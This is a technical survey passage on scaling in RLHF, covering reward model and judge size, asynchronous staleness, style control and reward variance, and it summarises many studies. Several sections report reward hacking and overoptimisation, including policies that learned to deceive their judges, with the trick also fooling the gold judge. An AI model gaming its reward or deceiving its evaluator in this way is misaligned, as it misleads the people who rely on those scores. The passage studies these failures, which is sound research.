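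Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, show why the number of updates isn't a sufficient measure of staleness. They used automatically checked rewards, with no learned reward model. If the policy that generates responses is replaced every S updates, it is on average (S − 1)/2 updates behind. With learning rate η, the difference between the two policies' weights is then at most roughly proportional to

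η · (S − 1)/2

In 1B and 3B Llama models, the highest stable learning rate was roughly proportional to 1/S. If training is stable up to a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ with S = 8, it should be stable only up to about 5 × 10⁻⁷ with S = 32.

Runs above this limit collapsed after a time roughly inversely proportional to the learning rate η, so halving η could only double the time before collapse, not prevent it. The same relationship held for an 8B Qwen model with S = 16, but the constant depended on the model and the setup, so a developer can't assume that a learning rate and level of staleness that are safe for one model will be safe for another. Song and colleagues also warn that a long period of rising reward doesn't show that a run is stable.

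Other researchers have changed the algorithm to tolerate older responses. *COPC* (2026) adjusts both the policy update and the estimated advantages in a method related to PPO. Its gains persisted when responses were 64 steps old, and it ran 1.7 times as fast as ordinary PPO. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) replaced the reinforcement learning objective and tested models from 410M to 7B. The smallest and largest models came from different families, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size.

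### Newer methods and the sizes they cover

Ono and colleagues developed a method for cases where the reward model is wrong about whether a response is better or worse than average. Such an error gives the advantage the wrong sign, so training makes a bad response more likely. Their method, SignCert-PO, estimates how easily a small change in the reward model's output layer would flip the sign:

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

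A is the advantage, h is the reward model's internal representation of the response (a list of numbers), and h̄ is the average of h over the responses to the same prompt. The method multiplies A by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets how cautious the method is.

Suppose two responses have representations at a distance of 2 from the average, and their advantages are 1.0 and 0.2. Their Δ values are then 0.5 and 0.1. With ε = 0.05, the first response keeps 90% of its advantage and the second keeps 50%. If Δ is smaller than ε, the multiplier is negative and the update changes direction.

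SignCert-PO needs only one reward model and none of that model's training data. Ono and colleagues tested it on Pythia and Qwen2.5 models of several sizes against plain Dr.GRPO, a variance-penalised ensemble and two other methods. It had the highest win rate in most settings.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that updates the reward model as the policy changes. R2M gives the reward model the policy's internal activations as well as its text. After each step, it retrains a small part of the reward model on a new comparison between the responses that the reward model scored highest and lowest. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, for two algorithms other than PPO. The reward model had 8B parameters in every run.

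| Policy | RLOO | RLOO with R2M | GRPO | GRPO with R2M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 21.9% | 24.8% | 22.7% | 25.8% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 28.4% | 34.5% | 29.5% | 35.6% |

The 8B policy gained about twice as many percentage points as the 3B policy. On the Elo scale, the gains are nearly 30 points at 3B and nearly 50 at 8B, so the difference doesn't come only from the higher starting win rate. But the two policies come from different families, and either family or size could explain the difference. On Reddit summaries, R2M raised the win rate by about six percentage points, but the researchers tested only a 2.8B policy.

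Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, used PPO, but only with 8B policies. Their reward model adds up many non-negative factors, most of them close to zero, a design meant to reduce its reliance on features such as length. They report that PPO with this reward model raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks by 12.2 points for one Llama policy and 6.6 for another. However, the individual benchmark scores in the same table give average gains of only 7.5 and 0.2 points. About two thirds of the 7.5-point gain comes from one benchmark, TriviaQA, where accuracy rose from 33% to 72%.

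The preference results are more convincing. Two human experts compared 50 pairs of responses from the first policy and its starting model. On average, they preferred the policy in 51% of cases and the starting model in 31%.

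## Larger policies and reward models on reasoning and chat benchmarks

Most tests of fixes for overoptimisation used policies with 8B parameters or fewer. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained policies of up to 200B and found that the larger ones gained fewer points on reasoning benchmarks. A year later, NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* compared reward models of up to 72B. In both studies, a larger reward model made the policy better at mathematics, but their chat results conflict.

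### Policies from 9B to 200B

Hou and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI, trained more than 20 models from the GLM family with PPO or GRPO. The policies and reward models had 9B, 32B or 200B parameters. About 40% of the data was general chat, and the rest was split evenly between mathematics and programming.

For chat, the reward models learned from human preferences with the usual pairwise loss. For mathematics and programming, they learned to predict the probability p that a response was correct, with a loss of −log p for correct responses and −log(1 − p) for wrong ones. If p is 0.8, the loss is 0.22 when the response is correct and 1.61 when it is wrong. The reward on reasoning tasks is an estimate of correctness, so PPO optimizes roughly what the benchmarks measure. This wasn't true of the reward models in the earlier OpenAI and Anthropic studies.

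With the 32B reward model, RLHF raised the average score across three benchmarks by 4.4 points for the 9B policy but only 1.9 points for the 200B policy. The benchmarks were MATH (competition problems), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems).

Hou and colleagues call this "inverse scaling", a phrase that usually describes tasks on which larger models perform worse than smaller ones. Here the 200B policy still improved, but by less than smaller policies did.

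### Points gained and errors removed

A stronger model has fewer errors left to remove, so equal progress can look smaller in percentage points. For example, a model that improves from 40% to 50% accuracy removes a sixth of its errors, and a model that starts at 80% removes the same share by reaching 83.3%.

The 9B policy started with an average of 32.3%, so it got 67.7% of the questions wrong, and a gain of 4.4 points removed 6.5% of those errors. Hou and colleagues did not publish the starting scores of the 32B and 200B policies, so we can't calculate their shares. The 200B policy gained 1.9 points, which would be 6.5% of its errors if it had started at about 71%, more than double the 9B policy's score. If it started at 50%, RLHF removed only 3.8% of its errors. A start of 71% seems high for a 2024 model on these three benchmarks, so the share of errors removed probably fell too.

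*Nemotron-Cascade* includes the starting scores for this calculation. NVIDIA trained an 8B and a 14B policy with GRPO against the same 72B reward model. Both policies write out their reasoning before they answer. AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students. ArenaHard is a chat benchmark where a judge model compares each answer with the answer from a fixed rival model, so an "error" in the table is a lost comparison.

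| Benchmark | 8B: points gained | 8B: errors removed | 14B: points gained | 14B: errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard | 18.2 | 64% | 16.2 | 70% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 10.6 | 24% | 9.2 | 25% |
| GPQA Diamond | 3.1 | 9% | 3.0 | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 3.1 | 4% | 4.3 | 7% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.6 | 16% | 1.5 | 11% |
| AIME 2025 | 3.5 | 12% | 0.7 | 4% |

On ArenaHard and LiveCodeBench, the 14B policy gained fewer points than the smaller policy but removed at least as large a share of its errors. It gained less by both measures only on AIME, and on AIME 2025 the two policies' gains differ by less than one problem out of 30. The policies differ in size by less than a factor of two, so these results can't establish what happens at 200B. But they show that a smaller gain in points isn't enough to conclude that RLHF works less well on larger policies.

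The share of errors removed isn't a neutral measure either, because the questions a strong model still gets wrong tend to be hard.

RLHF also harmed instruction following more in the smaller policy. Scores on IFEval, which tests checkable instructions such as word limits, fell by 20.8 points at 8B and 13.6 points at 14B. NVIDIA's researchers think the reward model gave higher scores to qualities that people like but that can conflict with strict instructions. They reversed the drop with a later stage of training.

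### Other reasons for the smaller gain

Hou and colleagues also trained the policies against a 200B reward model, and the gain still shrank as the policy grew, although they show those results only in a graph. A reward model smaller than the policy therefore can't be the whole explanation. It may be part of it, because the 32B reward model was less than a sixth of the size of the 200B policy and may have been unable to rank two of that policy's solutions correctly.

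The researchers suspect that inaccurate rewards add noise to training. They normalised the rewards within each group of responses to the same prompt, as GRPO does, and this could make the noise worse for strong policies. The rewards below are invented.

| Four responses to one prompt | Rewards | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Three correct, one wrong | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.10 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |
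| All correct, scores differ by chance | 0.92, 0.92, 0.92, 0.90 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |

Training pushes the policy away from the last response equally in both cases, even though that response has nothing wrong with it in the second. A 200B policy gives only correct responses to more of the prompts, so more of its training could be driven by such meaningless differences. Hou and colleagues didn't test this.

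Using the same training settings for every policy size may also matter. Gao and colleagues' larger policy also gained less, and it changed more slowly. If the 200B policy had moved less far from its SFT model by the end of training, longer training might have produced some of the missing gain. Hou and colleagues did not report this distance, measured as KL divergence, by policy size.

Later experiments on mathematics and tool use differ on whether larger models benefit more from reinforcement learning. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), a 4B model scored higher than a 1B model before reinforcement learning on mathematics but didn't gain more from the training. Adding mathematical text to the 1B model's pretraining increased its gain much more than making the model larger did. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), however, 7B agents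 learned faster and more steadily than 1.5B and 3B ones, and their lead grew during training. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that larger models needed less data and compute to improve at mathematics, but that each increase in size added less to this advantage.

Task difficulty could reconcile these findings. The 1.5B tool-using agent struggled to make progress early in training when rewarded only for complete success. A policy has little to learn from when it almost always fails or almost always succeeds, because nearly all its responses get the same reward. The formula behind Anthropic's square-root law implies the same thing, since the gain at a given KL is proportional to the standard deviation s of the starting model's rewards. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, s = √(p(1 − p)), where p is the chance of success, so s is 0.22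 when p is 5%, 0.50 when it is 50% and 0.30 when it is 90%. Making the policy larger would then increase the gain on tasks that are too hard for small models and reduce it on tasks that they can already do.

*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a positive trend with model size in PPO training. Its methods for choosing and ordering training prompts beat a baseline on both a small and a large model. This doesn't show whether larger policies gain more from RLHF itself, because the result concerns the methods' advantage over the baseline.

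### One 9B policy with two reward models

Hou and colleagues also kept the policy at 9B and compared reward models of 9B and 32B, trained on the same data. The table gives the scores when the policy generated four responses per prompt during training. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| | Before RLHF | PPO, 9B reward model | PPO, 32B reward model | GRPO, 9B reward model | GRPO, 32B reward model |
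|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 48.2 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 51.5 | 52.8 |
| GPQA | 27.8 | 30.1 | 32.6 | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 21.0 | 24.0 | 24.3 | 21.0 | 24.3 |
| GSM8K | 85.3 | 85.0 | 86.5 | 86.1 | 86.9 |
| MMLU | 71.4 | 71.0 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 72.0 |
| Average | 50.7 | 52.3 | 53.5 | 52.0 | 53.6 |

With PPO, the larger reward model raised the average gain from 1.6 to 2.8 points. The difference was slightly bigger with GRPO, which has no value model, so a larger value model can't be the cause there.

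More responses per prompt partly made up for a smaller reward model. With 16 responses instead of four, the 32B reward model's lead over the 9B one shrank from 1.2 to 0.6 points with PPO and from 1.6 to 0.8 with GRPO. Nearly all of the change came from better results with the 9B reward model.

The larger reward model didn't help on every benchmark. After PPO with this reward model and 16 responses, the policy scored 69.4 on MMLU, two points lower than before. On AlignBench, a Chinese chat benchmark from which the researchers had removed the mathematics and reasoning questions, the smaller reward model produced clearly better results. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one had fitted noise in the preference data. This is plausible, because people often disagree about which chat response is better, while a mathematical answer is normally right or wrong. But the researchers didn't test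 this explanation by retraining the reward models on cleaner preferences.

Using the reward models for best-of-n raised scores on the four reasoning benchmarks far more than PPO did. Best-of-n has an advantage, since it gets n attempts at every test question and the trained policy gets one. Still, the gap means that the reward models could identify correct solutions that the policy hadn't learned to give on its first attempt.

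In a separate experiment, the researchers varied the number of questions and the number of solutions per question in the data for a mathematics reward model. A total of 55,000 solutions could come from all 11,000 questions with 5 solutions each, or from an eighth of the questions with 40 each. For the same total, more questions gave better best-of-n results than more solutions per question. This makes it more likely that the variety of prompts contributed to the improvement that Aouad and colleagues later found.

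### Reward that rises while scores stay level

Hou and colleagues collected more than 200,000 prompts to see whether longer training would keep improving the policy. The reward rose steadily throughout, but scores on MATH and LiveCodeBench rose quickly at first and then only slightly.

This means the reward model's score was a poor guide to when training had stopped being useful. It isn't overoptimisation in the strict sense, because the benchmark scores didn't fall. Hou and colleagues recommend a moderate number of good prompts for the policy and as much varied data as possible for the reward model. They also think a larger reward model and four to eight responses per prompt are worth the extra compute.

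### How style control works

On chat benchmarks, a rising score may itself be misleading, because judges tend to prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers. Style control is a statistical correction for this. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced it for Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It adds a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

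P(A beats B) = σ( s_A − s_B + γ · z )

Here s_A and s_B are the two models' strengths, z describes how the answers differ in style, and γ measures how much voters care about each difference. A regression estimates the strengths and γ together from all the votes. The strengths then predict which model would win if both answers had the same style.

For answers of a and b tokens, the length difference is

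(a − b) / (a + b)

which the regression rescales before use. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, and answers of 40 and 20 tokens by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. LMSYS treats the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages in the same way.

Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, eight times the largest of the three formatting coefficients. Between two equally strong models, an answer one unit longer on the rescaled measure would win 56% of the votes. With the correction, GPT-4o mini dropped from 6th to 11th place on the leaderboard and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

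*RSI Arena* (2026) reports that style control has been the leaderboard's default since May 2025. The study estimated the length coefficient from its own votes at 0.17 in one stage and 0.39 in the next, with wide margins of error. A coefficient from one set of votes may therefore not suit another.

ArenaHard applies the same regression to the verdicts of an AI judge. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, tested the correction by giving Llama 3.1 70B different instructions about style.

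| Instruction | ArenaHard score | With style control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| Give more detail | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Use more formatting | 44.9 | 34.9 |

Asking for detail raised the ordinary score by nine points without any training, but style control removed the whole gain. With style control, the formatted answers scored about seven points lower than those written without instructions, so either they were worse or the correction was too large.

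The regression can't separate these two cases. LMSYS warns that its analysis is observational, and that length and quality can have a common cause. For example, a solution that shows its reasoning may be both longer and better. If RLHF teaches a policy to explain its answers properly, style control may remove some of the real improvement. The ordinary score is probably too high for a policy that has learned to write more, and the controlled score may be too low.

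### Reward models from 7B to 72B

*Nemotron-Cascade* used style control to compare reward models. NVIDIA's researchers trained 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B Qwen2.5 models on the same 82,000 comparisons, then used each as the reward model to train the same 7B policy with GRPO.

With style control, the policy trained against the 72B reward model had the highest ArenaHard score. The paper shows the scores for the four sizes only in graphs, but it gives exact figures for the 7B reward model in three runs with different methods of stabilising training.

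| Training against the 7B reward model | Steps | ArenaHard | With style control | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| KL penalty, equal weight for each response | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 53.2 |
| The same, with bounded rewards | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 51.2 |

The last run has the highest ordinary score but is worse than the second run on both other measures. Over its extra 400 steps, the policy seems to have learned more about style than about giving better answers. The training curves are consistent with this, since the policy's answers grew longer as its reward rose.

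Exact scores are also available for the 72B reward model, but with a different, 8B policy. In two runs, style control lowered that policy's ArenaHard score from 91.0 to 89.4 and from 90.0 to 89.1. In Elo, these drops are 33 and 17 points, compared with 15 to 35 for the 7B reward model. They are smaller in raw score than the drops of 2.1 to 5.0 points in the table because a point is worth more Elo near the top of the scale. These scores therefore don't show that the larger reward model made the policy rely less on style. The evidence for that is in the graphs, which compare the reward models on the same policy.

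On AIME 2025, the policy scored about 3 points higher with the 72B reward model than with the 7B one, which is roughly one more problem out of 30. Part of this difference may be because RLHF with the 7B reward model lowered the policy's score. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) gives the score before RLHF as 53.6, slightly above all three results with the 7B reward model. If the two papers tested the policy in the same way, RLHF with the 72B reward model raised the score by 1 to 3 points. On programming, the reward model's size changed the score by less than 1 point.

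The researchers excluded mathematics prompts from this training. The reward model judged mathematics unreliably, so including these prompts had lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2 points. They attribute the gains on reasoning benchmarks to less rambling and repetition, which leaves more of the limited response length for useful reasoning. Hou and colleagues measured a different kind of gain, since their reward model had learned to recognise correct solutions.

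Training was also less stable with small reward models. With the 7B reward model, training with the first method in the table collapsed after only 350 steps. Giving each response equal weight, whatever its length, and bounding the rewards extended this to 950 steps. To bound the rewards, the researchers normalised them within each group and applied the tanh function, which keeps every value between −1 and 1. A reward one standard deviation above the average becomes 0.76 and one three standard deviations above becomes 0.995, so a single extreme score can't dominate an update. With the 72B reward model, training was stable without these measures, and adding them made no clear difference. They may therefore be most useful to developers who can't afford a large reward model.

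The choice of pretrained model can matter more than size. On RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model picks the better of two responses, the four Qwen2.5 reward models scored between 92% and 95%. A newer 14B model, Qwen3, scored 46% in its reasoning mode, which is worse than guessing, and 92% with that mode switched off. Starting from the 72B WorldPM model, which had already been trained on millions of forum votes, helped early in training, but the final score was about a point below that of ordinary Qwen2.5.

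The chat results still conflict with those of Hou and colleagues, whose smaller reward model did better on AlignBench. Unlike NVIDIA's, their reward models had to learn correctness and preference together. Hou and colleagues also reported no style-controlled scores, so their smaller reward model may have done well partly by encouraging a style that the benchmark's judge scored highly.

Some gains from a reward model remain after controlling for style. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), policies trained against a reward model on chat prompts averaged 729 tokens per answer on AlpacaEval, compared with 400 for those trained on mathematics prompts. Controlling for style lowered the ArenaHard scores of the policies trained on open-ended prompts by only 2.4 to 2.9 points, and the ranking stayed the same.

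Developers have used other methods besides larger models to keep answers short. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA replaced the 72B reward model with a 235B generative one, which writes its judgement as text. It still adjusted the rewards for length and added a bonus for good answers that were concise.

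## Generative reward models from 0.6B to 14B

Most of the reward models described so far give each response a single number. A generative reward model, or judge, is a language model that writes its verdict as text, and some judges write out their reasoning first. In October 2026, Raychev and colleagues found that making either the judge or the policy larger generally led to better short stories. They also found that judges that reasoned first were more accurate on fixed data, but training with them usually produced worse policies.

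### How a verdict becomes a reward

In these experiments, the judge is given an instruction and two replies, A and B, and chooses the reply that fulfils the instruction better. An answer-only judge writes just the letter, while a reasoning judge writes out its reasoning first. The order of the replies can affect the verdict, so the researchers presented each pair in both orders and dropped it if the judge chose a different reply each time.

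Verdicts of this kind are enough for online DPO, which only requires the better of two responses, but PPO needs a number for each response. There are several ways to get one from a judge. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared each of the policy's responses with a fixed reference answer and gave a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used GRPO and had the judge score each response from 0 to 9. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. For example, if a judge assigns a probability of 20% to a score of 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8, the reward is 7.1.

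### Sixteen runs on creative writing

Raychev and colleagues used a 32B Qwen3 model as their gold judge. It was trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories written for the same prompt, with the higher-voted story counted as the better one, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They used its verdicts on about 22,000 pairs of human-written stories to train smaller Qwen3 judges of 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B.

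They then trained a 4B policy against judges of all five sizes, and policies of 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B and 8B against a 4B judge. That makes eight combinations of sizes, each with an answer-only judge and a reasoning judge. Most runs lasted about 460 steps. Every 10 steps, the gold judge compared the policy's stories with others to compute an Elo rating.

The researchers fitted a formula to the average of each run's five highest ratings. It gives these gains in Elo:

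| | Answer-only judges | Reasoning judges |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling the policy's size | 176 | 119 |
| Doubling the judge's size | 136 | 116 |

A lead of 176 points predicts a win rate of 73%, and a lead of 136 points predicts 69%. The formula's six coefficients were fitted to only 16 runs, so it summarises these runs and may not predict others.

The two rows also measure different things. The policy figures include the larger policy's better starting point, so they don't show how much more it gained during training. The judge figures don't have this problem, because the policies trained against different judge sizes all started from the same 4B model.

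With answer-only judges, the 4B policy kept improving as the judge grew larger than the policy. It scored 1,467 with a 4B judge, 1,513 with an 8B judge and 1,630 with a 14B judge. That is about 90 points per doubling of judge size, less than the fitted 136, so the gains must have been steeper among the smaller judges. With reasoning judges, the 14B judge did slightly worse than the 8B one (1,437 versus 1,488).

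Whether a larger policy or a larger judge helped more also depended on the type of judge. With answer-only judges, an 8B policy with a 4B judge scored 1,645, compared with 1,513 for a 4B policy with an 8B judge. With reasoning judges, the 4B policy with the 8B judge did better, scoring 1,488 compared with 1,402.

Raychev and colleagues ran no PPO experiments, so some of their results may not carry over to it. Online DPO ignores how much better the preferred response is, whereas PPO is sensitive to the size of the reward. PPO also has a value model and clipped updates, so the step at which a policy peaks could be quite different. The benefit of a larger judge is the result most likely to hold, since Gao and colleagues found the same benefit with PPO and ordinary reward models.

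### Early peaks under reasoning judges

The early peaks, near step 130 for the 8B policy and step 320 for the 4B policy, came from runs with a 4B reasoning judge. With the same judge, the two smaller policies peaked near the end of training. With a 4B answer-only judge, the 8B policy peaked at step 450 and the 4B policy at step 420. The early peaks therefore depended on the judge as well as on the policy's size.

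The surviving KL records from these runs were smoothed or otherwise processed, so they can't show whether the policies peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, as Gao and colleagues' 1.2B and 6B policies did.

The 4B policy's decline under the reasoning judge is a clear case of overoptimisation. Between steps 320 and 460, its rating from the judge it was trained against rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. (These ratings come from a different pool of comparisons than those above.) Another 4B policy, trained against a 4B reasoning judge that was not trained on story preferences, had a gold rating of 542 at step 460. Training the judge on story preferences had raised the policy's peak gold rating, but the policy had lost that advantage by step 460.

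Policies trained with answer-only judges had not yet reached that point. Of the KL coefficients tested, from 0.1 down to 0.002, the lowest gave the highest gold rating, so in these runs a strong KL penalty mostly held back improvement.

### The more accurate judges trained worse policies

At every size, reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge's labels more often than answer-only judges did. But training with answer-only judges produced the better policy in seven of the eight matched settings. The table gives their lead in peak gold Elo.

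| Policy | Judge | Lead of answer-only judge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |

With the 4B judge, the lead grew with policy size, but it showed no such trend across judge sizes. The intervals cover only the uncertainty from the comparisons used to compute the ratings, so results from a second training run could differ by more than the intervals suggest.

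Answer-only judges were trained with supervised fine-tuning on the gold judge's verdicts, while reasoning judges were trained with GRPO and a reward for reaching the right verdict. The reversal could therefore come from either the reasoning or the training method.

Comparing reasoning judges with each other avoids this problem. The researchers saved a 4B reasoning judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than the final version, which had 50 more steps of training and 82.3% accuracy.

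High gold ratings didn't guarantee good writing. With a 4B policy and a 4B answer-only judge, 94% of the policy's stories at its peak shared the same opening line. The gold judge receives only two stories at a time, both for the same prompt, so it can't detect this repetition across prompts.

Raychev and colleagues also had a 235B Qwen3 model compare the best stories from the two types of run, using 40 prompts for each of the 4B and 14B judges. It chose the answer-only policy's story in 42 of 80 comparisons. The answer-only policies would have won about 60 if their Elo leads of 135 and 269 under the gold judge had held. The result is compatible with a small advantage for either side, but not with one that large. The gold judge is an answer-only model, and may share some preferences with the answer-only judges that learned from it.

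### A test in which reasoning judges did better

Liu and colleagues found the opposite earlier in 2026. They trained Qwen3 judges of 1.7B to 14B parameters on scores from a gold judge, GPT-OSS-120B, which is an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The policies had 4B to 8B parameters.

Among judges that didn't reason, larger ones generally delayed overoptimisation and led to a higher peak score from the gold judge. None prevented it, and every policy trained with these judges ended with a high score from its own judge and a poor one from the gold judge. Policies trained with 4B and 8B reasoning judges kept improving on the gold judge's score during training.

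The researchers read the responses and found that the strongest of these policies had learned to deceive the judge instead of doing what the user asked. The same trick worked on the gold judge and on GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark. The rise in gold reward therefore didn't mean that the responses had improved.

The judges' training may explain part of the conflict with Raychev and colleagues. The successful reasoning judges had first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, as Raychev and colleagues had, the policies trained with those judges overoptimised in the usual way. At 4B, the two kinds of reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge almost equally well, scoring 85.9 and 85.1 on a measure where 100 is perfect agreement. The length of policy training also matters, because Liu and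 colleagues' gold scores rose sharply only after 700 to 1,000 steps, and Raychev and colleagues' main runs ended at about 460.

### Why accuracy on fixed data can mislead

Raychev and colleagues measured the judges' accuracy on stories written by people. During training, however, the judges compared stories written by the policy, which changed with every update, and they may have been less reliable on those.

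Accuracy also counts every error equally, even though some affect training more than others. A wrong label changes the DPO loss from −log σ(z) to −log σ(−z), where z is again the difference between the two responses' implied rewards. Since σ(z) and σ(−z) add up to one, the gradients of these losses differ by exactly ∇z. The harm from a wrong label therefore depends on ∇z, the direction in which that pair pushes the model's parameters. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 10% of pairs. If the first judge's errors are random, their effects largely cancel out. If the second judge's errors all favor stories that end with a moral, their effects add up, and the policy learns to end stories with a moral.

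A judge can also give the right verdict for a bad reason. Lai and colleagues used PPO to train an 8B Qwen3 policy with each of two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. The judges' accuracy on three benchmarks differed by less than one percentage point. The policy improved steadily with the 14B judge, but with the 32B judge its average score collapsed even as its reward rose.

The researchers then compared the judges' explanations with reference explanations. On one benchmark, 59% of the 32B judge's correct verdicts were based on the wrong reasons, such as a preference for bullet points, compared with 40% for the 14B judge. Across the judges they tested, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the trained policy's average score. When they counted a verdict as correct only if the reasons were also right, the correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.96. However, this result covers only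 a few judges, some of which the researchers had trained to do well on this measure.

The same experiments provide a small test of judge size with PPO. The table shows the policy's average score on eight benchmarks, which was 53.9 before training.

| How the judge was trained | 8B judge | 14B judge |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 58.1 | 59.1 |
| Rewarded for the right verdict | 57.6 | 59.4 |
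| Rewarded for the right verdict and reasons | 59.7 | 61.7 |

The larger judge added one to two points in each row. Training the judge to give sound reasons added about as much, so the 8B judge in the last row did slightly better than the 14B judge trained on verdicts alone.

### Reward models that score everything alike

With PPO and similar algorithms, a reward model can be useless even if it ranks every pair correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain this through reward variance, which measures how widely the scores of a policy's own responses to a prompt are spread:

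V = E[ ( r(x, y) − r̄ )² ]

Here r̄ is the average reward over the policy's responses to prompt x. The s in the formula behind Anthropic's square-root law is the square root of V.

Razin and colleagues proved that when the variance V is small, the gradient is small and stays small for a long time. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), so a thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum time ten times longer. This minimum applies to both the gold reward and the proxy reward. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small updates.

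The best reward model therefore depends on the policy. In the invented example below, a small policy produces only poor and fair answers, and a large policy produces only good and excellent ones.

| Answer | Reward model A | Reward model B | Small policy | Large policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 | 0.2 | 50% | 0% |
| Fair | 2 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Good | 2.9 | 1 | 0% | 50% |
| Excellent | 3.1 | 3 | 0% | 50% |

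Reward model A ranks all six pairs of answers correctly. Reward model B makes one mistake, placing the poor answer above the fair one, so its accuracy is 83%.

For the small policy, the variance is 1 with A and 0.01 with B. A is the better choice, since B gives a weak signal that points the wrong way. For the large policy, the variance is 0.01 with A and 1 with B. The push towards a response is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average, so the push towards the excellent answer is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 with A and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 with B. The large policy therefore learns ten times as fast with B, even though B is the less accurate reward model.

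GRPO's normalisation would remove the difference in this example, but it would also magnify a real reward model's random errors, which could easily be larger than the 0.2 gap between good and excellent answers. Razin and colleagues multiplied all rewards by a constant in early tests, and it didn't change their results.

To test the theory, the researchers trained a 2.8B Pythia policy against six reward models. They used RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO that has no value model. Five of the reward models were trained on different mixtures of responses from the policy and from other models. The researchers made the sixth from the gold reward model by dividing its scores by 1,000 on half the prompts, which didn't change how it ranked responses to the same prompt. The table shows three of the six.

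| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained only on other models' responses | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Gold scores, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate ones did. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' responses. The second correlation is negative partly because one of the six reward models was built to be accurate and unhelpful. A combination of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

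For about the first two passes, one of the trained reward models worked better than the gold reward. Accuracy mattered more later, when policies trained against inaccurate reward models levelled off or got worse. Developers can therefore tolerate more reward model errors in short runs than in long ones.

Razin and colleagues also trained several policies against four public reward models, and the best reward model depended on the policy. One 2B reward model had the highest variance for every policy and raised the proxy reward the most, but it was too inaccurate for the gold reward to rise with the proxy reward.

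The theory doesn't explain Raychev and colleagues' reversal, because online DPO uses only which response in a pair won, regardless of the margin. The nearest equivalent to a small margin in their runs is a pair that the judge can't rank consistently in both orders of presentation, and the program discards such pairs.

### Accuracy as a guide to choosing a reward model

How well accuracy predicts the result depends on how the reward model is used. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tests whether a reward model can pick the best of several responses. Across 113 reward models, scores on this benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with the results of best-of-16 sampling. Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the reward model's scores, so the size of the gaps between them doesn't matter. Razin and colleagues showed that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for this method.

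The same benchmark predicted results much less well with PPO. The researchers trained an 8B policy against 17 reward models. Those with low benchmark scores did worse, but all those scoring between about 50 and 68 gave similar results. Some top-scoring reward models hardly helped the policy because they had started from a different base model than the policy. A developer who replaces a small reward model with a larger one from another family may therefore lose more from the mismatch than they gain from the extra size.

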